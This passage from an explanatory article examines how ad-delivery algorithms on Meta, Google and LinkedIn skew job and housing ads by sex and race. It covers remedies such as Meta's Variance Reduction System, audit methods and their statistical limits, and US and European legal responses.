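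| Value of the best other ad, man and woman | No rule, men and women | Equal numbers, men and women | Equal numbers and the same total, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3¢ and 10¢ | 90 and 34 | 55 and 55 | 62 and 62 |
| 3¢ and 37¢ | 90 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 45 and 45 |

With moderate competition, equality helps women, though fewer people see the ad in total. With very strong competition, showing the job ad to a man and a woman who are both certain to click would bring in 40 cents, no more than the other two ads are worth, so the platform does best by showing the job ad to nobody. In the researchers' own runs, this happened once the alternative ad for women was worth about 35 cents.

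Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to require the platform to keep the total number of impressions the same. It can then no longer comply by cutting impressions, and at least one group must gain them. The platform bears the cost unless it passes it on to advertisers, which Baumann and colleagues say regulation would have to prevent. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar minimum for the VRS.

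The cost also depends on what "equal" means. In another simulation, women clicked an average of 0.5% of the time, far less often than men. Showing the ad to equal shares of men and women reduced the platform's income from the ad spaces involved by 4%. Showing it to equal shares of the men and women who would click reduced that income by about 0.01%, because the software was already close to doing that.

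The second standard is easier to meet because it uses clicks to measure interest. The VRS aims at the harder standard. It treats everyone in the targeted audience as an equally suitable viewer, so it doesn't have to judge who is interested. This assumption is crude, but less so for a rental flat than for a nursing job.

The simulated platform predicts clicks perfectly and has no real auction, so the percentages are not estimates of Meta's costs. The model also leaves out how advertisers would react. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical marketing paper, models advertisers who change their spending in response to fairness policies.

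### Splitting the budget

An advertiser could avoid the VRS's hidden bid changes by splitting its budget into a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues tried this with the same six ads. They compared the combined results of four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

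This suggests that much of the VRS's cost comes from Meta's design and could be avoided without making delivery less fair. Splitting was compared only with the VRS, so it may still cost more than running an uncorrected ad. Employers and landlords can't use the method on Meta themselves, because the rules forbid targeting job and housing ads by sex. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates of race it already uses for the VRS.

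Real campaigns on Google gave more modest results. In *Into the Unknown*, Isabel Corpus and Allison Koenecke of Cornell University describe their work with the state agency whose ads for people starting businesses had gone disproportionately to men. The agency asked Google to optimize one campaign for clicks and another for conversions, meaning a second click on the agency's website. US rules on job and housing ads didn't apply, so the agency could target by sex.

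Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group by itself. Leaving these users out would have been a bad choice for a public service, because research suggests they are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements: a campaign for women alongside one for men and unknown users, and a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknown users. They split the money equally and ran the test for six weeks in January and February 2025.

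The table gives men's share among users whom Google had labelled male or female.

| Measure | Original campaign | One sex plus unknown users | One sex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click campaign, spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Click campaign, impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversion campaign, impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users reduces skew at a moderate cost. That seems to overstate the effect in the click campaign, where men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points either way. Targeting one sex at a time reduced skew more in that campaign, but in the conversion campaign it turned a slight lean towards women into a larger one towards men.

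Equal spending didn't produce equal delivery because women cost more to reach. Judging by the figures for the one-sex click campaigns, an impression cost about 10% more for a woman than for a man. To get equal impressions at those prices, the agency would have had to spend about 52% of its money on women and keep adjusting that share as prices changed.

Splitting the budget by sex also raised the agency's costs. A thousand impressions cost the least in the original campaign, more when the agency targeted one sex plus users whose sex was unknown, and the most when it targeted one sex alone. The split campaigns ran at a different time of year from the original, so some of the difference may be seasonal.

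### Limits inside the auction

The VRS counteracts a skew after it appears. A platform could instead write limits on skew into the auction rules, so that the winners as a whole satisfy them. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) shows how to do this while earning as much revenue as the limits allow. A method that improves the auction in small steps can usually get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so the paper restates the problem in a form where this can't happen. On auction data from Yahoo, the method gave each advertiser even coverage of different types of user. The platform lost little revenue, and the size of each advertiser's audience changed only slightly.

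That result is encouraging because it suggests that fair delivery needn't shrink audiences by a tenth. But it comes from recorded data, and advertisers in a live auction would respond to the new rules. Nasr and Tschantz (2020) left the auction alone and instead changed the advertisers' bids to satisfy a limit on differences by sex. Their approach makes sense where advertisers do their own bidding. Meta controls both the bids and the auction on its platform, so it could use either method.

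Imana and colleagues raise the simpler possibility of letting people switch off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads while keeping them for everything else. That would help people who know they are looking for a flat, but it would do less for someone who has never thought of warehouse work and so has no reason to change the setting.

### Does the VRS still run?

As of December 2026, it is not publicly clear whether the VRS is still running. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said since then whether the system has stopped or the targets remain in force. *Into the Unknown*, published that month, describes the VRS as operating on housing, job and credit ads. Meta had also planned to extend it to insurance and other financial products from January 2025.

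Sources disagree about which characteristics the VRS adjusts for. *Into the Unknown* includes age, while Ebadolahi wrote in June 2025 that the system covered only race and gender. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024.

Meta may well have kept the system, since it is already built and the Fair Housing Act still applies. But outsiders can no longer assume that housing ads meet the 2023 targets. They could check by repeating the paired test, for about $40 a pair.

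### A new target and a new proxy

Variance is a proxy for access to housing and jobs, much as clicks are a proxy for interest, and it can improve even when access doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests looking for harm in whatever the target omits. The settlement omits reach, which fell by about a tenth in the outside test. In their model, reach would fall to its minimum, but it didn't here, partly because Meta still earns money by delivering ads.

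The new target is still better than none. A housing ad that would have gone mainly to one race now has a more even audience, which no earlier fix had achieved. Counting people instead of impressions, and forbidding any fall in the total, would make it harder to meet the target by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people or by showing it to fewer people in the group that saw it more.

It would still be a proxy, because equal numbers of men and women can see the ad without it reaching the people who want the job. In the earlier example, 20 of the 60 women who wanted the warehouse job would have scrolled past the ad. If software that predicts clicks perfectly has to show the ad to 50 men and 50 women, it picks the 40 women who will click, then fills the last ten women's places from the other 960. On average, fewer than one of those ten places goes to a woman who wanted the job, even though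 the variance is still zero.

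## How can a badly fitting objective be detected?

The usual figures for an ad campaign would not show that the warehouse ad isn't reaching women. In the earlier example, an audience of 100 men produced six clicks, and an audience of 100 split evenly between men and women produced five. If showing the ad 100 times costs $10, each click costs $1.67 with the all-male audience and $2 with the mixed one. The predictions were also accurate, so the campaign looks best on clicks, cost and accuracy when no women see the ad.

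People outside the platform are unlikely to notice either. The employer may learn that 70% of viewers were men, but it can't tell whether that is unusual. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, contrast harms that users can't see with the racial bias in Twitter's photo cropping, which ordinary users helped to expose because they could see the results. Users can't see skew in who is shown a job ad, so somebody has to look for it deliberately.

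### Changing only the ad

If one of two paired ads reaches many more men than the other, as happened with job ads on Facebook in 2019, the cause is how the platform handles their content. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the objective is a bad fit, because the two jobs may suit different people.

Both ads may be skewed even if their audiences match. If the warehouse ad and an ad for forklift drivers each reach an audience that is 80% men, comparing them would show no difference. Strong competition for women's attention could also push both ads towards men equally. Auditors therefore pick ads they expect a biased system to treat differently, such as one for a job held mostly by men and one for a job held mostly by women. A team inside the platform can also compare each ad's viewers with everyone who was eligible to see it, a group that outsiders can only estimate.

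### Changing only the objective

A more direct test is to run the same ads with a different goal, such as views instead of clicks. If the skew shrinks, the original goal was probably causing part of it.

In a 2021 audit of job ads on Facebook, Imana and colleagues found that skew shrank for all three kinds of job when they set the ads' objective to reach instead of conversions. But the skew remained significant in most runs, so something else in Facebook's system was contributing too.

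The two ads in each pair ran at the same time, but the researchers ran the reach and conversion versions at different times and on different lists of people. Those differences could explain some of the narrowing, although it is reassuring that the results moved the same way for all three kinds of job.

*Into the Unknown* describes a second example, from a government agency's Google campaigns for people starting businesses. Two of the campaigns had identical settings except that the objective was clicks in one and conversions in the other. The click campaign's ads went more often to men, who were also more likely to click. The conversion campaign's ads went slightly more often to women, who were also slightly more likely to convert.

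That fits the idea that the objective matters, but doesn't prove it. The conversion campaign leaned towards men in some weeks and women in others, and the researchers could not isolate the causes inside Google's system. The two campaigns also drew on the same searches, so one may have affected whom the other reached.

If ad delivery stays skewed after the advertiser changes the campaign goal, the system's objective may still be the cause. Facebook's software responded to pictures that people couldn't see even when the advertiser asked only for reach, so the "reach" option may still rely on predictions about who will find an ad interesting. Only the platform can switch those predictions off completely and check whether the skew changes.

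### Comparing the ranking with a standard from the domain

Neither of these tests shows whether a skew is justified. For that, the tester needs a standard that comes from the domain itself and doesn't depend on clicks. For a job ad, one candidate is equality of opportunity:

share of qualified men who see the ad = share of qualified women who see the ad

Suppose 9,000 women and 1,000 men in an area hold a nursing licence, and an ad for nurses reaches 450 of the women and 20 of the men. That is 5% of the women and 2% of the men, so a licensed man was less than half as likely to see the ad. This gap is easy to miss when looking only at the audience, because an audience that is 96% women looks natural for nursing.

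A gap like this means the system ranks people by something other than their ability to do the job. Finding no gap is reassuring only to the extent that the test defines "qualified" well. If a platform defined it as resembling people whom employers had hired before, it could pass the test while repeating any bias in past hiring.

The 2021 audit's pairs of jobs with similar requirements were an indirect version of this test, which Facebook failed and LinkedIn mostly passed.

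The health-care study by Obermeyer and colleagues is the clearest direct example. The software it examined would have passed a check on accuracy but failed a comparison with patients' actual illnesses. To run a similar test, an ad platform would have to collect new data, perhaps by asking a sample of users about their qualifications and the work they want.

### Counting the people left out

Platforms record how people respond to an ad, but those records can't show how people who never saw it would have responded. A platform could find out by showing the ad to a small random sample of eligible people, whatever the software predicts about them, and asking whether they want the job after they have read about the pay and hours. If many people the software ranks low say yes, it is overlooking people who want the work. If very few do, less is lost by leaving them out. None of the audits of job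 ads has done this, and an outside advertiser can't order random delivery.

A simpler check is to count the different people in each group who saw the ad and calculate what share of the eligible group they make up. The count should include groups that matter for the particular ad, even if they are not the usual legal categories. For example, ads for a public nutrition benefit in California consistently reached too few Spanish speakers, as *Into the Unknown* notes.

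Audits can leave people out too. Those based on voter lists miss anyone who isn't registered to vote, and leading methods ignore users whose sex or race is unknown. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 men, 800 women and 600 people of unknown sex. Men make up 56% of the viewers whose sex is known, but they would be 42% of all viewers if everyone in the unknown group were a woman, and 67% if everyone in it were a man. *Into the Unknown* simulates several plausible mixes of men and women among the unknown users, and its conclusions held under most of them.

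### How wrong labels hide a skew

To compare groups, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. Platforms rarely report race, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) show that errors in these estimates make a real skew look smaller.

The reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose everyone is either Black or white. A share p of the people labelled Black really are Black, and a share q of those labelled white really are white. A share a of Black people see the ad, and a share b of white people do. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their own group, then:

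share of people labelled Black who see the ad = pa + (1 − p)b

share of people labelled white who see the ad = (1 − q)a + qb

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

The true gap is a − b, so the labels multiply it by p + q − 1. Suppose 20% of Black people and 30% of white people see the ad, a gap of 10 percentage points, and 80% of the people under each label are labelled correctly. The auditor will find that the ad reached 22% of the people labelled Black (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30%) and 28% of those labelled white. The measured gap is 6 points instead of 10, because the factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.

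If each label were correct only half the time, the factor would be zero and the auditor would see no gap, however large the real one was. With paired ads, auditors compare the Black share of two audiences, and the same factor applies when both labels are equally accurate.

Real labels can be much less accurate than 80%. Imana and colleagues tested the standard method on 100,000 North Carolina voters, labelling people when the estimated probability was above 50%. About half the people labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. With these error rates, the factor is about 0.36.

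The table applies the same error rates to two hypothetical ads. Both target 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled white. The neutral ad reaches 6.5% of each group. The skewed ad is 13% less likely than the neutral one to reach a Black person and 13% more likely to reach anyone else.

| Labels | Neutral ad, Black and white viewers | Skewed ad, Black and white viewers | Gap in Black share | z-score |
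|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 975 and 975 | 848 and 1,102 | 6.5 points | 4.1 |
| Estimated | 975 and 975 | 975 and 1,066 | 2.2 points | 1.4 |

An auditor with correct race labels easily detects the skew. When the labels are estimated, half of the people labelled Black are not Black, so the skewed ad gains as many viewers in that group as it loses. The z-score then falls below the researchers' threshold of 1.64, and the auditor finds no significant skew.

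When there is no skew, the shares a and b are equal and the measured gap is zero, however bad the labels are. Wrong labels can therefore hide a skew but don't tend to create one, so a finding of skew based on estimated labels is more trustworthy than a finding of no skew.

This reasoning depends on mislabelled people being typical of their true group, which may not be true. For instance, the software is more likely to label a Black man white if he lives in a mostly white area, and such a man may use Facebook differently from other Black men. Imana and colleagues make a similar assumption and leave the more complicated case to later work.

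To correct for this, they estimate the labels' error rates from records that contain people's true race, such as voter files. They then use the platform's totals to work out how strongly it must have favoured one group to produce the observed counts. This lets them estimate how many Black and white people actually saw each ad and repeat the significance test with the corrected numbers. In the simple case above, this means dividing the measured 6 points by 0.6 to get 10.

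In simulations, the correction detected skews that the ordinary test missed. With an audience of 10,000 and about 650 impressions per ad, the missed skews made Black users 8% to 26% less likely to see an ad than without the skew. The range was narrower with larger audiences.

However, the correction may make the test detect skew too readily. Dividing by 0.6 restores the size of the real gap but also magnifies random variation, so the evidence is no stronger than before. The researchers apply the usual test to the corrected counts as if they had observed them directly, and they acknowledge that their method accounts only for the expected error, not for variation around it. They have not yet tried the method on real ads.

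Better labels and more viewers are safer remedies. Raising the threshold for a label from 50% to 70% cut the share of people labelled Black who were white from 47% to 38%, but left fewer people to advertise to. If labels are 80% accurate, the measured gap shrinks to 0.6 of the true gap, so an auditor needs about 2.8 times as many viewers (1/0.6 squared) to detect it.

Auditors should also calculate how large a gap their test could have missed. With 1,000 viewers per ad, labels that are 80% accurate and the usual 95% confidence level, a test would miss a true gap of 7 percentage points about half the time. Finding no skew in such a test is weak evidence against smaller gaps.

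Meta's Variance Reduction System estimates race by the same method, with the same 50% threshold, so Meta could also be underestimating racial skew in its housing ads. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because Meta compares each ad with its eligible audience instead of with another ad.

### What outsiders can't test

Outside audits are slow and fairly expensive. The 2021 audit took several months of preparation and nearly $5,000 of advertising, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000, according to Imana and colleagues. These are small sums for a regulator, but researchers have to pay again each time they check whether a platform has changed.

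They also lack data about people. Only a few American states publish voters' race, and many of the voters on an uploaded list have no account that the platform can match. LinkedIn matched only about 12% of the names in the 2021 audit. For one of the audiences, it also hid the location of 31% to 44% of each ad's viewers, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' sex. If the people who remain differ from those who are missing, the results may not apply to LinkedIn's users in general.

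The methods are also hard to reuse. The 2021 audit relied on the number of women in each employer's workforce, and such figures don't help test housing ads or detect skew by religion or disability.

Outsiders can't see the bids and predictions behind an ad's delivery, which is the most serious gap. Imana and colleagues note that advertisers don't even learn what each user cost them. Counting impressions can be inconclusive even for a platform's own staff. Twitter's researchers found that its personalised timeline amplified the political right more than the left but could not establish why from impressions alone, as Imana and colleagues point out.

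Platforms can also obstruct research. Facebook shut down accounts belonging to New York University's Ad Observatory, a project that studied its ads.

### Audits with the platform's help

Imana and colleagues propose that platforms let approved auditors test the predictions directly:

1. The auditor sends the platform a trial ad and a list of users whose sex, race or other relevant attributes the auditor already knows.
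2. The platform calculates how relevant its software considers the ad to each user, without showing it to anyone.
3. The platform adds random noise to the scores and returns them as a distribution, so that the auditor can't work out any one person's score.
4. The auditor compares the distributions for different groups, such as equally qualified men and women.

The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would look almost the same with or without any one person's data. The platform also keeps its code, training data and model private. The researchers calculate that, because of the noise, a test of whether equally qualified people get equal scores for a job ad would typically need about four times as many people as it would without the noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

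Because this test would involve no auction, rival advertisers and the time of day couldn't affect the result, and the auditor could try many ads without paying to run them. Lower scores for equally qualified women would show that the predictions themselves favour men. Equal scores would show that the predictions favour neither sex, but competition from other advertisers could still skew delivery, as it may have done for Lambrecht and Tucker's ad for science careers.

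The proposal was only a design when it was published, and it needs a platform's cooperation. Auditors would also have to trust that the platform used the same model on the trial ad as on real ones.

Auditors could measure skew in the whole system by asking for noisy totals of the people each ad reached. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) suggests a tool for such queries and estimates that a major platform could build it in six to twelve months. It also warns that the noise can hide small but important effects in minority groups, which are often the ones auditors most want to study.

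### Researchers' access to data in Europe

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get platforms' data. It applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, and covers companies including Meta, Google and LinkedIn (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 of the act gives researchers two kinds of access. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts. They can also apply for private data, which the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says can include the history of what a platform recommended to its users. For private data, a national regulator vets the researchers and passes approved requests to the platform. The research has to concern risks within the EU, but the researchers can work anywhere.

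A study of skewed job ads would almost certainly need private data, and the process for requesting it is new. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and opened its application portal on 28 October. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data that same day, as they describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), and learned on 19 February 2026 that the Irish regulator had rejected their application.

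By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access, some of them about advertising transparency, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access, although a Commission official said the process was improving.

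Access to public data has also been uneven. Bruns (2026) recorded in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*, notes from a conference that September, that X was rejecting about three-quarters of applications while TikTok was approving about three-quarters. The Commission has already fined X for breaking the act.

It is also unclear how much private data a successful applicant would get. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on online propaganda, points out that the rules don't settle which categories of data platforms must provide. Researchers have to justify exactly what they need, which is hard when they don't know what the platform holds.

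The most useful ad-delivery records would be the bids, the estimated action rates and the number of people reached in each group. With these, researchers could separate the effect of competition from that of prediction. They would still have trouble studying race, because European data on it is scarce.

### Before reusing an objective

A team inside a platform doesn't face most of these obstacles. It can see the predictions, control delivery and run every test before real job seekers depend on the system. The table gives a procedure for a team about to use an existing objective in a new domain.

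| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what people lose if the system passes them over, and whether they would ever find out. | Judgement. Data can inform this, but it can't decide how much a missed job matters. |
| 2. With people who know the domain, choose a standard that doesn't depend on the objective, such as equal chances for equally qualified people. | Judgement about which standard to use. The health-care study is evidence that such a comparison can expose a problem that accuracy hides. |
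| 3. Decide how large a gap would stop the launch, before seeing any results. | Judgement. |
| 4. Check how accurate the demographic labels are, and work out the smallest gap the tests could detect. | Evidence, from algebra and simulations. |
| 5. Run paired items from the new domain and compare their audiences. | Evidence, from repeated audits of Facebook. |
| 6. Run the same items under a different objective and see whether the skew moves. | Limited evidence, from one audit of Facebook and one advertiser's campaigns on Google. |
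| 7. Compare the system's ranking with the standard from step 2, group by group. | Evidence from health care, but only indirect evidence from job ads. |
| 8. Show some items to a random sample, and ask people the system would have left out whether they wanted them. | Judgement. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has published such a test for job ads. |
| 9. Repeat the tests after any major change to the model. | Judgement, since a result from an old model may not hold for a new one. |

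The first three steps take little more than a few meetings and should come first even when the team is in a hurry. Without them, a team that finds a 10-point gap has no agreed way to decide whether it matters, and the click and cost figures will usually favour launching.

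## Who is responsible for discrimination that nobody intended?

If the warehouse ad reaches mostly men, the employer can say its targeting was neutral, and Meta can say it never programmed its software to favor men. Discrimination law developed to address decisions made by people, such as a landlord who turns a family away, but here nobody decided that women shouldn't see the ad.

Authorities in the United States and Europe have mostly treated ad delivery as the platform's own conduct, but under different legal theories. No court appears to have decided after a full trial whether skewed delivery of job or housing ads is unlawful.

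The employer may be responsible too. AlgorithmWatch warned that advertisers who use skewed delivery could be breaking the law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident. But only Meta can fix the skew on its platforms, and it would have little legal reason to do so if employers alone were liable.

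### The federal housing case

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened its case against Facebook in August 2018 and issued a formal charge on 28 March 2019. Much of the *Charge of Discrimination* concerns targeting options, such as a map tool that let advertisers exclude an area by drawing a red line around it. But it treats delivery as a separate violation, because Facebook "alone, not the advertiser" chose who saw each ad.

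HUD alleged that Facebook's software used people's sex, along with close proxies for race and other protected attributes. It also argued more broadly that even if the software didn't use sex, sorting people by the pages they like would largely sort them by group, because those likes vary sharply between groups. HUD concluded that the system worked "just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class. That is a fair description of the result, but it leaves open whether a company that never sought the result should bear the same responsibility for it.

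The charge also covered prices. It quoted a 2016 Facebook help page, which explained that if men were cheaper to reach than women, the system would "automatically spend more" of the budget on men. HUD's regulations forbid charging different prices for housing ads because of sex. Competition from other advertisers likely caused the skew in Lambrecht and Tucker's science-careers ad, but on this view it would not excuse a similar skew in a housing ad.

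HUD alleged that an advertiser who specifically targeted a group missing from an ad's audience would still fail to reach it. That seems too strong, because the split campaigns that Imana and colleagues later ran did reach the groups they targeted.

Facebook said HUD's charge surprised it because it had been working with the agency and had taken "significant steps" against discrimination. According to Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019), the company said the talks failed because HUD demanded user data "without adequate safeguards". Facebook's privacy concern was real, but measuring who sees an ad is hard without data about users. Hudson Valley Press' *HUD Charges Facebook With Housing Discrimination* (2019) reported that HUD's general counsel, Paul Compton, said an "opaque and complex" delivery process did not exempt Facebook from the law.

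HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The complaint used both main theories of US discrimination law. The disparate-treatment claim was that Meta had knowingly designed a system that classified people by protected characteristics. The disparate-impact claim was that the system harmed protected groups, whatever Meta intended.

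Meta settled at once and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, so no judge ruled on either theory. The settlement binds Meta but sets no precedent for other platforms.

### Section 230 and the college ads

Platforms often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. If a landlord writes "no children" in a Facebook post, the landlord is responsible for those words. Ad delivery raises the question of whether the law also protects a platform when it chooses who sees an ad.

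The most direct test so far is a lawsuit over college ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta in February 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of steering ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users, much as Imana and colleagues had found in their tests. The case rests on the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws.

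Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2025. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she applied a three-part test for Section 230 protection:

1. The defendant provides an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information at issue came from someone else.

Meta's Section 230 protection failed on the third part. The harm the Equal Rights Center alleged came from Meta's own steering of the colleges' ads by race, not from what the ads said. Williams also rejected the argument that Section 230 should apply because Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

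Other courts may disagree, since deciding who sees what is a large part of publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about posts by Hamas, a federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when its algorithms matched content to users. However, a California appeals court let a case proceed over insurance ads that allegedly reached men and younger people but not women and older people, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability in Case*.

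Such rulings don't make platforms liable for everything in an ad. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits* describes a claim that failed partly because the plaintiff hadn't shown how Meta's algorithm contributed to the fraud. A complaint about skewed delivery, by contrast, is entirely about what the algorithm does.

Meta also argued that the Equal Rights Center had shown neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams held that it was enough at this stage to identify a specific practice (the delivery algorithm) and connect it to a racial disparity. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the Center will have to prove them later. Meta has objected that the complaint gives no figures for how many Black users in the District saw these ads or were worse off as a result. The lack of figures could be a serious problem at trial, because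 Imana and colleagues ran their tests on voters in North Carolina.

The consumer-protection claim avoids some of this difficulty. Meta tells users that it shows them relevant and valuable ads. The Center argues that this is misleading if race partly determines which college ads users see. Under the District's law, the Center doesn't have to show that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

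The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as ongoing in September 2025, and the court appears not to have issued a judgment on the merits since.

The Fair Housing Act applies to anyone who publishes a discriminatory housing ad or causes its publication, but Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers employers, employment agencies and unions. A platform can argue that it is none of these. In 2022, the group Real Women in Trucking nonetheless asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to investigate Meta for sex and age discrimination in job ads.

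### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review both pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on the theory. Meta's settlement was therefore eligible for review.

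Agencies then acted on the order. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The instruction would have covered any part of the truck drivers' complaint that was still open and relied on that theory alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, though those rules didn't apply to ad delivery. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations for housing and leaving the question to the courts.

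None of this repeals the underlying law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims too. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But private plaintiffs rarely have the data that a federal investigation can demand, which matters a great deal when the evidence is in ad auction data.

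Local laws therefore matter more than they did in 2022. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* presents the Washington case as a model for using these laws, and notes that few other cases are only about ad delivery.

### The Dutch and French decisions

European regulators addressed skewed delivery more directly, through the law on indirect discrimination. A complainant presents facts that suggest a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, but doesn't need to show what happened inside the software. The company then has to disprove the disadvantage or justify the practice.

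The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the first case on 18 February 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's-rights organisation. It treated showing job ads on Facebook as a service, which brought Meta's Irish subsidiary under Dutch equal-treatment law. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta failed to rebut it.

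The Institute focused on how the software learns from clicks, which can lead it to pick up stereotypes and reinforce them if nobody checks, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Meta acknowledged that sex could be one of the algorithm's inputs but did not show that this wouldn't promote stereotyping. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it had done so.

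The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that some ads in the tests had also gone more often to certain age groups. Evidently the Institute did not treat every difference in delivery as unlawful.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. It has also pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by sex, but the complaint was about ad delivery.

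France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two French women's groups. In one of Global Witness's tests, 94% of the people who saw an ad for a childcare job were women. In its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the watchdog explains that such results create a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. It counts harm to both sexes, since each misses ads for jobs held mostly by the other. Women may lose more if the jobs held mostly by men pay better.

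The Défenseur recommended that Meta make job ads non-discriminatory within three months. Meta rejected the finding (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, November) and said it was "assessing its options" (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

The three months ran out in January 2026. The watchdog's annual report, published that April, describes the decision but mentions no response from the company. The Défenseur's decisions aren't binding. If a company ignores one, the watchdog can issue an injunction with a deadline and then name the company in a special report. There is no public sign that it has done either in this case. The Dutch decision isn't binding either, so official bodies in both countries have found discrimination without yet forcing Meta to change anything.

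### Job ads under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates some systems before anyone complains. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", but doesn't mention housing ads.

A company that provides a high-risk system must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. It must check its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also test the system against measures that are set in advance and suit the system's intended purpose, and click rate alone would be a weak measure for job ads.

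Meta could argue that its ranking models are for ads in general and are not "intended" for recruitment. That would be hard to defend, because in Europe too Meta asks advertisers to declare their job ads and applies special rules to them. The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose little risk, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, as ad-delivery systems do.

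These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Meta replaces its ad models often, so its ad system may not stay exempt for long.

### Intent, effect or failure to check

The legal approaches differ in what a complainant or regulator has to prove.

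| Approach | What has to be shown | Platform's main defence |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | The platform treated people differently because of a protected attribute | Its software didn't do so, or the company didn't mean it to |
| US disparate impact | A specific practice caused a disparity | The practice serves a legitimate purpose, and no less harmful alternative would do |
| European indirect discrimination | Facts suggest that a neutral practice disadvantages a group | The practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means |
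| Dutch duty of care | The facts suggest discrimination, and the platform can't show that it checked | It monitored delivery and acted on what it found |
| EU AI Act | The provider skipped required checks, whether or not anyone lost out | The system isn't high-risk, or the checks were adequate |

Suppose a platform delivers a warehouse job ad using the same objective it uses for shoe ads, gives the software no data on sex, and never checks who sees the ad. A disparate-treatment claim, which requires intent, would probably fail because nobody chose to treat women differently. A company can benefit from not checking under this test, since measuring the skew and doing nothing would give its opponents evidence that it knew.

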